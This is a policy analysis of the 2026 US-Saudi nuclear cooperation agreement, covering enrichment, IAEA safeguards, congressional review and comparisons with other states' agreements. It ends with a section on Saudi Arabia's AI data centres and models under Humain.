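The last row matters most. If the IAEA received intelligence about a hidden centrifuge workshop outside Riyadh, it could ask to go there under the Additional Protocol. Under the bilateral agreement, inspectors could visit a covered site, and if that did not answer their question, the two governments would have to consult the agency "without delay" about how to resolve it. The Arms Control Association concludes that Saudi Arabia would probably not have to open the workshop. The United States could press it to, but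 an American government that valued the reactor business might be reluctant to start a dispute.

The arrangement is weaker than a compromise proposed in Just Security, an American law and policy journal. Under that proposal, bilateral safeguards would have let the IAEA investigate undeclared activities while easing Saudi fears about inspectors entering sensitive government or cultural sites. The final agreement addresses those fears, but apparently by leaving out the right to investigate. The two governments could have limited how inspectors behaved at a palace or a religious site without limiting the whole arrangement to covered sites.

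In its own assessment, the administration describes the bilateral agreement's purpose narrowly, as giving "added confidence against the possible diversion" of material to a bomb. Diversion means taking uranium from a known programme. A secret plant that used Saudi ore would divert nothing from a covered site, and inspectors without access to Saudi mines and mills would struggle to estimate how much ore it might have.

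### The administration's defence

The administration and its allies say the agreement protects against a weapons programme and brings business to American companies. The Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) calls the agreement the legal foundation for a "multi-billion-dollar partnership". According to WNYC's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia*, an official memo says the United States does not support a Saudi weapons programme and cooperation is limited to peaceful uses.

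Supporters are right that the gold standard is not normal American practice. Of the 26 agreements Menton counts in force, only those with the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan meet it. But Menton also finds that every American partner except Argentina and Brazil has accepted the Additional Protocol, whereas Wright claimed that only two had. The Saudi agreement is therefore fairly ordinary in not banning enrichment, but very unusual in omitting the Protocol and in planning for an enrichment plant.

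It may also conflict with rules that the United States urged other exporters to adopt. Under guidelines from 2011, the 48 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group should transfer enrichment technology only to a state with an Additional Protocol in force. The guidelines make an exception for a state that, "pending this", applies other suitable safeguards approved by the IAEA's board. The bilateral agreement needs the board's approval, so the administration could try to use the exception. But "pending this" suggests that the state is on its way to accepting the Protocol, and Saudi Arabia has shown no sign of that. The guidelines are not binding. The unclassified risk assessment does not discuss this possible conflict.

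The administration's other main argument is competition from Russia and China. It said American "inaction and indecision" had allowed competitors to get ahead in the nuclear trade, PBS reported. Supporters also repeat Rick Perry's 2018 warning that Russia or China would otherwise win the work on weaker terms.

The argument is good for reactors but weaker for enrichment. Russia and China, both members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, already cooperate with Saudi Arabia, but neither has supplied it with enrichment technology. Rosatom, the Russian state company, also prefers to sell fuel for the life of its reactors, so it has a commercial reason not to help customers make their own. Washington could probably have competed for the reactor contract without offering a path to enrichment, although Riyadh might then have refused to sign.

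### Will American companies get the work?

Saudi Arabia "agrees to partnering with Qualified Suppliers" for reactors, fuel and the rest of the fuel cycle. A company qualifies if it holds or has applied for a licence from the US nuclear regulator, or has funding or authorisation from the Department of Energy. The two governments can add other companies by written agreement. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. signs nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that the agreement commits the kingdom to American reactor suppliers, but the public definition could also cover foreign ones.

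This clause is the most original part of the agreement. The administration calls it "an unprecedented commercial provision". Menton thinks it would most likely benefit Westinghouse, whose AP1000 is the main large American reactor on offer. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an industry estimate of 12,500 American jobs for 25 years. It is unclear how the clause affects the four foreign companies that have already bid for the first two Saudi reactors.

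The estimate may be too high. The Arms Control Association says American reactors will probably cost more and take longer to build than Russian or South Korean ones. The Bush administration promised reactor sales when it negotiated a nuclear agreement with India, but no American company has sold a reactor there since the agreement was completed in 2008. American companies could also lose some of the fuel contracts that usually follow a reactor sale if Saudi Arabia has its own enrichment plant.

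The supplier clause also affects safeguards. A large part of Saudi Arabia's programme will fall under the consent right and the extra inspections if it buys mostly from Americans, but much of the programme could fall outside both if it buys elsewhere. The clause may restrain enrichment more than the non-proliferation terms do, because it covers "all other aspects of the nuclear fuel cycle". On a strict reading, Saudi Arabia could not buy centrifuges from an unapproved foreign company. Whether that reading holds may depend on the side letters.

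### What each side asked for and got

| Issue | American request | Saudi request | Result in the public text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | A ban, at least for the term of the agreement | Freedom to enrich, and later an American-built plant at home | No ban; covered uranium only after a study and with American consent |
| Enrichment level | No enrichment | Low-enriched fuel for use and export | 5 percent at first; up to 20 percent after another study |
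| Technology | Keep it out of Saudi hands | American help | No obligation to supply a plant; no centrifuge designs |
| Inspection | Additional Protocol | No Additional Protocol | Extra IAEA inspection at covered sites |
| Suppliers | A privileged place for American companies | Access to American technology and a choice of partners | Agreed suppliers, possibly including foreign ones |
| Legal minimum | All nine conditions in section 123 | Objections to some of them in earlier talks | All nine accepted |

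Accepting American consent was a larger concession than it looks. GAO found in 2020 that the Saudis were still resisting some of the terms that American law required. By accepting all nine, they gave Washington lasting rights over American-supplied material and spared the administration an approval vote in Congress that it might have lost.

The delay is a much smaller sacrifice for Saudi Arabia, because it has no power reactors to fuel and could not have built a working enrichment industry in two years. If the press report of a ten-year wait is correct, the sacrifice would be more serious.

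The supplier clause could be expensive. Saudi Arabia had four foreign bidders competing for its first reactors, and favouring American companies makes it harder to play them off against one another. Riyadh presumably thought American technology and the possibility of enrichment were worth it. The extra inspections are a smaller concession, since they mostly affect facilities where Saudi officials would expect a large American presence.

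Saudi Arabia therefore gave up some freedom over how and when it builds its programme, but kept the two positions it had defended longest: it can still enrich uranium one day, and inspectors still have no general right to look for undeclared nuclear work. The United States moved further from its original position than Saudi Arabia did, in large part because of trade and rivalry with China and Russia.

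### Why silence in Congress lets the agreement through

The foreign affairs committees of the two chambers have the first 30 days of the 90-day review, and the full Congress has the remaining 60. Long recesses do not count, so a review that began in August runs into December. If Congress does nothing, the agreement can take effect.

Both chambers of Congress would have to pass a joint resolution of disapproval to stop the agreement. Trump could veto the resolution, and Congress could override him only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If all 100 senators voted, 34 would be enough to uphold the veto.

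House Democrats, including Representative Gregory Meeks, proposed a measure in September to strike the agreement down, according to ABC News' *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced their own resolution on 15 October, Merkley's office announced in *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Krakoff, 2026). The two senators had already secured a vote, which Dunya News' *US senators expect vote after midterms on Trump's nuclear power pact* (2026) reported would come before 13 December.

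Markey called the agreement "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race in the Middle East" and argued that a country with so much oil, gas, wind and sun did not need nuclear power. Zengerle (2026), in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, reported that the resolution to block it was unlikely to pass both chambers. Markey's energy argument is weaker than his weapons argument, because a Saudi reactor could free oil and gas for export. The Emirates also have large oil reserves, and they built reactors without seeking an enrichment plant.

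The Senate was due to vote on 8 December on whether to take up the resolution, a step that required only a simple majority. WGAU reported that some Republicans might support it because they distrusted Saudi intentions or disliked the secrecy around the agreement. If that vote succeeded, the resolution would still have faced a final Senate vote, a Republican-controlled House that might not take it up, and an almost certain veto. The expected start date was 14 December, six days after the scheduled vote.

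Several prominent Republicans had once demanded much tougher terms. As a senator, Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote a bill with Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol and give up enrichment and reprocessing. Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said in November 2025 that any agreement should meet the gold standard. The agreement contains none of these terms, but Rubio helped submit it, and on the day of the vote Risch called it "safe, transparent" and good for American jobs. Some of its details may have persuaded them.

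Critics also object that Congress held no public hearings while reviewing a thirty-year agreement with two secret letters. Members could read the classified material, but outside experts could not check whether the administration was describing it accurately. At hearings, members could have asked Wright and Rubio about the ten-year wait, the black-box plant and access to undeclared sites.

### What the next Congress could do

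Democrats won majorities in both chambers on 3 November 2026, but the new Congress does not meet until January. In July the Council on Foreign Relations thought the new Congress might get to review the agreement. But the August submission meant the review would end in December, while Republicans still controlled both chambers.

After the review ends, the agreement still needs an exchange of diplomatic notes, which Trump has tied to the Abraham Accords. Nuclear cooperation also cannot begin until the IAEA's board approves the bilateral safeguards agreement and that agreement enters into force. The new Congress could therefore meet before the United States has supplied anything.

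By then it will be too late to use the special review procedure, but Congress can still pass an ordinary law. The law could block export licences until Saudi Arabia accepts the Additional Protocol, or forbid the transfer of enrichment technology. Congress set a precedent with the American agreement with China, when it held up exports until the president certified that China met certain non-proliferation conditions. Henry Sokolski and Sharon Squassoni, who wrote about the treaty's supposed right to enrich, argued in November that the new Congress should set conditions on the Saudi agreement too.

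Trump could veto that law as well, so the Democrats would need substantial Republican support. They would have a better chance with spending bills, which the president needs Congress to pass. Congress could refuse to fund the joint study or a Saudi enrichment plant, and it has restricted export finance for Saudi nuclear projects before. Committee chairs could also hold the missing hearings and press for the side letters to be published, neither of which requires the president's signature.

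Such restrictions would hurt American companies as well as Saudi Arabia. If Congress blocked reactor exports, Riyadh could turn to a non-American supplier and keep more of its programme outside the extra inspections. A narrower ban on transferring enrichment technology would avoid most of that problem by leaving the reactor trade open. It would stop the United States from building an enrichment plant in the kingdom, but Saudi Arabia could still look for one elsewhere.

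## Which states accepted the ban on enrichment, and why was Saudi Arabia let off it?

Only two of the 26 agreements in Menton's count, those with the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan, contain a binding ban on enrichment. The U.S. Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* also lists 26 agreements as of December 2024, covering 50 countries. Saudi Arabia's refusal to accept a ban was therefore ordinary. The kingdom stands out because it had openly threatened to get a nuclear bomb if Iran did, and still got an agreement with a path to enrichment.

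The figure of two in 26 makes the ban look less successful than it was, because many of these partners were never asked to accept it. In a message printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009), President Obama told Congress that the Emirati ban was the first in any American agreement of this kind. Many of the other agreements are older, and some partners, such as Japan, already had enrichment plants.

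A fairer comparison covers the governments that negotiated while Washington was debating whether to require the ban everywhere. In August 2012 the United States was in talks with Jordan, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Vietnam, and expected to begin talks with Taiwan, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Negotiating Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (2012). Of these five and the Emirates, two accepted a binding ban, Vietnam accepted a non-binding version, and the other three accepted neither.

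### Six governments compared

| State | Reliance on American protection | Other reactor suppliers | Own fuel plans | Nearby rival | American offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, 2009 | High, without a defence treaty | South Korea, France | None; policy of buying fuel | Iran | Nuclear trade, help with fuel supply, equal terms with neighbours | Binding ban |
| Taiwan, 2014 | Very high, without a defence treaty | Few | None | China | Renewal of existing trade | Binding ban |
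| Vietnam, 2014 | Low | Russia, Japan | None | China | New nuclear trade | Non-binding statement |
| South Korea, 2015 | Very high, with a defence treaty | Builds its own | Wanted to enrich and reprocess | North Korea | Renewal, with a path to enrichment | No ban; American consent required |
| Jordan | High | Russia | Hoped to use its own uranium | None comparable | New nuclear trade | No agreement by the end of 2024 |
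| Saudi Arabia, 2026 | High, without a defence treaty | Russia, China, France, South Korea | Full fuel cycle | Iran | New nuclear trade, with a path to enrichment | No ban; American consent required |

The Emirates had already renounced enrichment and reprocessing in a March 2008 policy paper, choosing long-term contracts for foreign fuel instead. The agreement made that policy an obligation to the United States. In return, the United States promised to "endeavor" to keep their fuel supply reliable, and approved in advance the shipment of spent fuel to France or Britain for storage or reprocessing. The Emirates also had to bring the Additional Protocol into force before receiving American exports, another first for such an agreement.

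They presented the promise as an achievement. The two governments signed the final version on 21 May 2009, and a statement from that day, later posted as the UAE Embassy's *President Obama advances US-UAE Bilateral Nuclear Energy Agreement* (2009), called it a "new global gold standard". The State Department spokesman who usually gets credit for the name used it a year later. The agreement took effect on 17 December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*. South Korea then built four reactors for the Emirates, and the Heritage Foundation estimates that American companies supplied about $2 billion of goods and services for them. Saudi Arabia once planned 16 reactors but has built none.

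Taiwan had more to lose than Saudi Arabia by refusing the ban. It was already running reactors under an American agreement due to expire in 2014, and it depended on the United States for protection against China. Few other governments would have risked angering China to replace the Americans. Saudi Arabia had no reactors to keep running, so it stood to lose only a future programme if negotiations failed.

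South Korea depended on American protection at least as much, but did not accept the ban. It had a large reactor industry and a commercial reason to want its own fuel. Its 2015 agreement with the United States let it enrich uranium to less than 20 percent if a high-level joint commission agreed. The United States opposed using that option until November 2025, when Trump reversed the policy. The two governments are now negotiating the scope of a South Korean programme, which will not include American enrichment technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). The Saudi terms could be more generous in this respect than those for South Korea, a treaty ally, because the Saudi study covers technology that Americans might deploy in the kingdom.

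Vietnam accepted a compromise. The preamble to its agreement renounces enrichment, but the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* points out that the preamble is not binding. Vietnam's legal commitment applies only to material covered by the agreement. Riyadh had accepted very similar language in the preamble to its 2008 memorandum. To save face in 2026, Washington could have asked the Saudis to repeat that language, but the public text leaves enrichment open.

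Jordan is the least documented case. Like Saudi Arabia, it had uranium deposits that it hoped to exploit, and it did not want to sign away the right to enrich.

Reliance on American protection does not explain these results by itself, since South Korea and Jordan both relied on it heavily. Having a rival nearby explains even less, because almost every government on the list had one. Whether a government planned to enrich explains the results better. Those that signed a binding ban had no plans to enrich, while South Korea, Jordan and Saudi Arabia all wanted at least to keep the option. Vietnam had no such plans either, but it also relied less on Washington and had a Russian supplier. With only six cases, this pattern is suggestive at best, but it implies that the United States mostly obtained the ban where it mattered least.

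In 2008 Saudi Arabia and the Emirates were in similar positions. Both governments said they would buy nuclear fuel abroad, and both feared Iran and relied on American forces. The Emirates made the promise binding within two years, before the 2015 nuclear deal accepted Iranian enrichment and before other governments had shown that refusing the ban carried little penalty. Saudi Arabia was still negotiating when both happened. An earlier and more determined American effort might have persuaded Riyadh to accept the ban, though the kingdom's later interest in a weapons option makes that doubtful.

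Saudi Arabia has also been reducing its reliance on the United States. In August 2026 it signed a mutual defence agreement with Turkey and Pakistan, according to The National's *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026).

### The Emirati right to reopen the terms

The Emirates protected themselves against being the only country in the region to accept the ban. Their agreement says that their terms must be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those the United States gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East in a civil nuclear agreement. If a neighbour gets better terms, the Emirates can ask to revise the agreement, but they would remain bound by the ban until they and the United States agreed on new terms.

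The clause covers cases like the Saudi agreement, which omits both the ban and the Additional Protocol. The Emirates had to accept both. American officials could argue that they have not yet approved any Saudi enrichment, but the clause refers to terms and conditions, and a procedure for approving enrichment is clearly a better term than a ban.

The Emirates do not appear to have invoked the clause. Menton and the Arms Control Association, both writing in September 2026, describe renegotiation as still possible. The Emirates may be waiting for the Saudi agreement to take effect.

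The Emirates raised the issue after the 2015 deal with Iran, according to Ganapathy's *US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). Their legal case was weak because the Iran deal was not an American agreement for civil nuclear cooperation. They kept the ban anyway, which suggests they still thought it served them. Ganapathy does not expect them to renegotiate immediately this time either, but she thinks they would react if Saudi Arabia began to enrich uranium.

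Eid thinks Abu Dhabi has neither the ambition nor the capability to run its own fuel cycle, and would more likely use the clause as leverage for F-35 fighters or some other American concession. That seems right for now, but the main reason for doubt is Abu Dhabi's worsening relationship with Saudi Arabia. It may no longer be content to buy fuel if a rival next door is enriching its own.

The clause could in principle have helped Egypt too, because American negotiators modelled it on a provision in their 1981 agreement with Egypt. But that agreement was due to expire in December 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance*, so Egypt probably has no claim today.

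### Would Russia or China have supplied Riyadh anyway?

Supporters of the agreement most often defend the American decision not to insist on the ban by saying that Saudi Arabia would otherwise have found another partner. They argue that the United States would then have lost its influence over the programme without preventing enrichment.

Jennifer Gordon takes this view in the Atlantic Council's *Experts react*. She writes that the only question was whether Riyadh would work with the United States and its allies or turn to Russia or China, so she counts the agreement as a victory for non-proliferation. Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement* made a more cautious version of the case in 2024. It argued that a Saudi renunciation would be preferable, but that holding out for one would guarantee failure and leave the programme to less demanding suppliers.

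Saudi Arabia encouraged this fear. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine, describes the reactor bids it sought from other countries as pressure on the United States. According to the law firm Steptoe, a Saudi commentator close to the royal court wrote a week after the 2026 signing that if the United States pushed too hard, "Saudi Arabia could partner with China instead". FDD (2026) reported in February that the Trump administration had also hinted that Saudi Arabia might get sensitive fuel technology from China.

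The argument is persuasive about reactors, but the United States made its concession on enrichment, and there is no public evidence that Russia or China offered Saudi Arabia an enrichment plant. Menton notes that neither country has shown much interest in transferring enrichment technology to its customers, and wants Congress to ask whether that has changed.

Russia and China both have a commercial reason for restraint, since a customer with its own enrichment plant buys less fuel. The evidence for this motive is stronger for Russia, which includes fuel supply in its reactor bids, but China would have the same incentive if it built the Saudi reactors.

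Some analysts are less confident that this restraint would last. Eid describes China as historically more flexible than the United States and thinks it could allow Saudi enrichment and share the know-how. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, which strongly opposes the agreement, thinks Riyadh would be more likely to get enrichment from Russia or China than from the United States in the near term, because American industry is not ready to supply it. The institute cites the missile plant that Saudi Arabia obtained from China as a precedent.

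That precedent shows that Beijing will sell the kingdom sensitive military technology, but it is weaker evidence that Beijing would sell it enrichment technology. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which discourages enrichment sales, but not to the equivalent group for missiles. A Chinese enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia would also have alarmed Iran, another of Beijing's partners.

The American concession could cause the competition that supporters fear. FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026) warns that Russia and China may abandon their restraint now that Washington has loosened its policy. Brookings raised the same problem two years earlier, asking how the United States could object if another country offered an enrichment plant to make its reactor bid more attractive.

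Competition probably influenced American officials, whether or not they judged it correctly. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the embassy in Riyadh warned about it as early as 2008 and Washington still pressed for a ban for years afterwards. There is also little reason to expect the agreement to pull Riyadh away from Beijing in general. The Quincy Institute (2024), which favours a smaller American military role abroad, argued that Saudi ties with China rested on economic and other interests that American concessions would not change.

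### Reactor sales and influence over the programme

The hope of selling reactors had weakened the American demand long before Trump. Gilinsky and Sokolski write that in 2013 Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, told the nuclear industry's trade association that exports were "a key strategic asset". She cited estimates of more than $500 billion in worldwide nuclear business over ten years, of which American exporters could win over $100 billion. Gilinsky and Sokolski add that the department preferred to negotiate case by case, and that its regional bureaus usually won arguments with non-proliferation officials.

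Saudi Arabia was the most tempting customer. Its plan for 16 reactors, a possible $100 billion sale, attracted companies such as IP3 International, which was led largely by retired generals and admirals and lobbied for nuclear exports across the Middle East. The plan has since shrunk to two large reactors and some small ones, but commerce is still central to the Trump administration's defence of the agreement. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the accords signed in July upheld "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation" while relying on American technology. PBS News' *Critics warn U.S. nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia could fuel proliferation* described a thirty-year arrangement exclusively for American companies.

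Sharon Squassoni's *Saudi Arabia’s Gilded Nuclear Sweetheart Deal* (Arms Control Association, 2026) draws a harsher conclusion from the same facts. Because Riyadh had been openly courting several suppliers, she writes, the United States appears to have "purchased exclusivity with sensitive nuclear technology".

The United States may have let Saudi Arabia off the ban in return for business that American companies will struggle to carry out. The Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that the two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, use reactor vessels and steam generators from South Korea and pressurisers from Italy. The main enrichment plant operating in the United States belongs to Urenco, a European company, and uses European centrifuges. An American firm, Centrus, can make centrifuges but has little experience of running them commercially. The United States is also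 short of enrichment capacity for its own reactors and will stop importing Russian fuel after 2028. These weaknesses make the sales less certain, but they do not show that officials had some other motive, because governments often overestimate export deals.

The wish to sell reactors explains why the United States kept negotiating. It explains the concession on enrichment less well, since an American reactor company gains nothing from a Saudi enrichment plant. The concession makes commercial sense only if American officials believed that Saudi Arabia would not sign without it.

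Some supporters gave more weight to the influence an agreement would bring. The Heritage Foundation argued in 2018 that it would let the United States shape the Saudi programme from the start, through training, safety rules and information about its facilities. The foundation thought the dispute over a ban turned "a practical negotiation into a theoretical question about sovereignty". It added that Washington had other means of pressure, such as arms sales and laws that cut off aid to countries trading in unsafeguarded enrichment technology.

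This was a reasonable case for dropping the ban, but it came with a condition that the Trump administration also dropped. The Heritage Foundation said that persuading Riyadh to adopt the Additional Protocol and give up its small quantities protocol would be "far more worthwhile" than getting a promise not to enrich. Brookings also wanted Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol, export its spent fuel, limit its stocks of the gas that centrifuges use, and promise not to separate plutonium. Of these requests, Saudi Arabia has met only one, by giving up its small quantities protocol.

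If Washington had mainly wanted influence over the programme, it would probably have fought harder for the right to inspect all of it. The desire for influence therefore explains the Biden administration's willingness to negotiate better than it explains the final terms.

### Ties between the leaders and Saudi patience

Eid writes of "intricate ties between the Saudi royal family and the president's circle", and says Saudi leaders saw Trump's presidency as their best chance of an agreement. Gilinsky and Sokolski wrote that during his first term IP3 had strong connections in the White House, and that Saudi officials seemed to believe little else mattered. Neither account documents a financial favour in return for nuclear terms.

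The history also suggests that personal ties explain only part of the exemption. Trump was already close to the crown prince in 2018, when his administration began demanding the full ban. Gilinsky and Sokolski attribute that change partly to the crown prince's threat to build a bomb if Iran did. They add that the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi later that year, and Israeli opposition to Saudi enrichment, made the demand harder to abandon. The Biden administration then began discussing an enrichment plant in the kingdom, despite having a much cooler relationship with Riyadh. Personal ties may help explain why the final negotiations moved quickly and why the United States stopped insisting on the Additional Protocol.

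Saudi patience matters more than the American motives, which would not have produced a concession if Riyadh had given in first. The kingdom could meet its electricity needs with oil and gas, so a delay of several years was a setback it could bear. American governments worked to shorter deadlines. Each new administration inherited the dispute, wanted something else from the Saudis, and had reason to see the ban as an obstacle its predecessor had failed to remove.

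The refusal also seems to have rested on a sincere grievance. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, an American security journal, it was difficult to convince the Saudis, as long-standing partners, to accept restrictions that other countries did not. The count of 26 agreements gave them a good argument, and every exception Washington made strengthened it.

But patience helped the Saudis only because American presidents wanted something from them. Biden wanted them to recognize Israel, and Trump later wanted a commercial success and to keep a partner from turning to China. Allison Minor, another of the Atlantic Council's contributors, thinks the 2026 war may then have made Washington more eager to reassure Riyadh and conclude the talks.

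The most convincing explanation combines these factors. The ban was a policy that no law required, and several other partners had already avoided it. Saudi Arabia lost relatively little by refusing the ban, while insisting on it made it harder for an American president to get other things from the kingdom. Competition with Russia and China then gave American officials a respectable reason to concede.

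### Abstinence or tolerance: how the forecasts fared

In 2018 the political scientists Nicholas Miller and Tristan Volpe described the American choice over Saudi Arabia as abstinence or tolerance. Washington could demand that the kingdom forgo enrichment, or accept some nuclear capability and try to limit it. Analysts on both sides made predictions that events have since tested.

The Heritage Foundation correctly predicted in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would probably find the ban unacceptable, but it was too optimistic about what the United States would gain by tolerating enrichment. It also dismissed the fear that one exception would lead to others, arguing that American policy in the region was already so inconsistent that there was no "slope on which to slide". Trump's reversal on South Korean enrichment came eight months before the Saudi agreement was signed, so the agreement did not cause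 it. Whether the Saudi exception will lead to others is still unsettled, and the Emirates will be a better test.

Gilinsky and Sokolski argued in October 2019 that the ban was regaining support. They thought the murder of Khashoggi and the crown prince's threats had made its value widely understood, and that the burden of proof now lay with its opponents. But they allowed that the White House might not insist on the ban and that Congress might be too weak to do so. Their caution proved more accurate than their optimism, since within four years the US government was discussing a Saudi enrichment plant.

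Brookings was right in 2024 that the United States could reach an agreement if it deferred the enrichment question. Its warning that Saudi Arabia would turn elsewhere if the United States insisted on the ban remains unproven. Saudi Arabia didn't turn elsewhere during the talks, but it may have been waiting because it expected the United States to give way.

Eid's forecast in late 2025 came closest to the actual terms. She thought the most likely outcome was an ambiguous agreement that neither authorised nor banned Saudi enrichment and left the question for later review. She also expected a ban on reprocessing, but the final text does not contain one.

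The most recent forecast concerned Trump's demand that Riyadh first recognise Israel. A July commentary in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) predicted that the Saudis would "call Trump's bluff by simply sitting back and waiting". By early December they were still waiting, and Trump had not dropped the demand.

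## What has Saudi Arabia built in AI, and what conditions has it accepted?

No Saudi organisation appears to train frontier AI. The state-owned company Humain builds data centres, rents out computing power and commissions Arabic models. It buys its most advanced chips from American companies, which requires American licences. To get the licences, Humain accepted security and reporting requirements and promised to buy nothing from the Chinese company Huawei. The published terms do not limit the size of the models Saudi Arabia may train.

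### Humain and its data centres

The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, set up Humain in May 2025. The state oil company Aramco has a 49 percent stake, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they can draw. Humain is targeting 1.9 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034, according to Hancock's *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (2026). Saudi Arabia's data centres of all kinds totalled 467 megawatts in early 2026, up from 68 in 2021, so Humain plans to build about four times that capacity by 2030.

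Most of its projects are at an early stage. Humain and a partner, DataVolt, have begun work on a campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reports that Humain is seeking a contractor for a second site, in Riyadh. *Saudi AI Ambitions Create a U.S. Opening* (Dent, 2026) lists several agreements with American companies from one week around the start of September. A larger order, for about 27,000 chips from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, followed in October, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026).

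| Project | Size | Stage in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oxagon campus | 1.5 gigawatts planned | Building the first 100 megawatts |
| Al-Saad site, Riyadh | 100 megawatts, with an option for 200 | Seeking a contractor, at about $1 billion |
| AMD and Cisco initiative | 1 gigawatt by 2030 | Announced |
| Together AI data centre | 250 megawatts | Announced |
| Nvidia expansion | Up to 84 megawatts | First chips due by the end of 2026 |
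| Amazon AI zone | 50 megawatts | Announced |

Adding these figures could count the same project twice, because one announcement may describe a building and another the chips that will go in it or the customer that will use it.

It is harder to establish how much computing capacity is running. Humain announced in September that its AI infrastructure was operational, but the chips it has been able to import limit its capacity. In November 2025 the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips to the company. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that this many chips would use about 100 megawatts, that Humain received some of them in December 2025, and that the United States has been slow to issue licences. The full 35,000 would supply only about 5 percent of the 2030 target. The largest American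 AI sites already draw around a gigawatt each.

The latest Saudi financing also puts more money into power infrastructure than into chips. On 8 November 2026 the state's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million (Arab News, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). About $293 million of this is for chips, enough for 25 megawatts. The other $373 million is for substations and power lines that could serve up to a gigawatt. Nexithon Technologies takes this as a bet that power connections will become scarcer than chips. A simpler possible reason is that Saudi Arabia can build substations whenever it likes but needs US permission to import the chips.

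Money to meet the targets is tight. The Public Investment Fund has told its companies to rely on it less, so Humain is preparing to sell shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029 and reportedly wants to raise a $2.5 billion fund for data centres. Iranian strikes on data centres in the Gulf during the war have raised insurance and security costs. Humain told Bloomberg in September that its timetable had not changed.

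### Who will use the computing power?

Foreign companies will use much of this capacity. Nebius, a cloud company headquartered in Amsterdam, became the first customer for Humain's campus at Neom, the new city the kingdom is building in the north-west, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 of the 84 megawatts in the expanded Nvidia plan are for an American customer that Humain did not name. If the plan's 27,000 chips are spread evenly across the 84 megawatts, about 11,000 would be left for everyone else, including Humain.

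Amazon is also opening its own cloud service in the kingdom. In *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, Combs (2026) expected it to start in 2026. Customers like these bring in revenue and give American companies a commercial interest in continued chip exports to Saudi Arabia.

Humain also invests in foreign developers. It took a stake in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. It has also outlined a $10 billion venture fund. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company would invest only in businesses that agreed to use Saudi data centres for some of their computing or to employ people in the country.

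An American company could therefore run, or even train, a frontier model in Saudi Arabia without any Saudi organisation knowing how to make it. Hosting the model would give the kingdom some influence, though much less than owning it would.

### Saudi models and the frontier

Saudi Arabia's own AI models focus mostly on Arabic. The Saudi Data and AI Authority, the government's AI agency, started the ALLaM family of language models, which Humain now runs. In August 2025, Humain launched a chatbot built on ALLaM 34B, which has 34 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Humain (2025) called the model the world's most advanced "Arabic-first" model and described it as sovereign AI built in the kingdom. Microsoft has since agreed to include ALLaM in some of its products.

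A year later Humain announced a much larger model, humain-m3, with 428 billion parameters. Humain (2026) called it "a frontier Arabic language model", but MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, developed it. According to the announcement carried by GDN Online, Humain commissioned the work, and MiniMax started from its own M3 line of models and trained the new one further on more than a trillion tokens (words and parts of words) of Arabic text.

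In Humain's tests, the model had a higher average score on seven public Arabic benchmarks than the frontier models it was compared with. This is good evidence that it handles Arabic well, but little evidence of how well it handles programming, mathematics or long independent tasks, where the leading American developers have pulled ahead. The model's underlying general ability came from MiniMax.

The two models suggest that Humain can train a mid-sized model but went abroad when it wanted a large one. Chips may have been one reason, since the first American ones had arrived only nine months earlier, and a shortage of experienced researchers is another plausible one. According to Middle East AI News (2026), Humain plans to publish the weights, the learned parameters that let others run the model, after safety training. A government that wanted to keep a strategic advantage from the model would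 probably not publish them.

Leber and colleagues report that Saudi officials have stressed applications of AI over training models. Dent, a former Pentagon official now at the Washington Institute, thinks Riyadh wants to hold the parts of the industry that give it the most leverage, which she lists as infrastructure, applications, data and a large group of regional customers. Humain does describe itself as a "full-stack" company, meaning that it works on everything from data centres to finished products, including models. That description fits a company that adapts other developers' models as well as one that intends to compete with them.

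### How Humain got its chips

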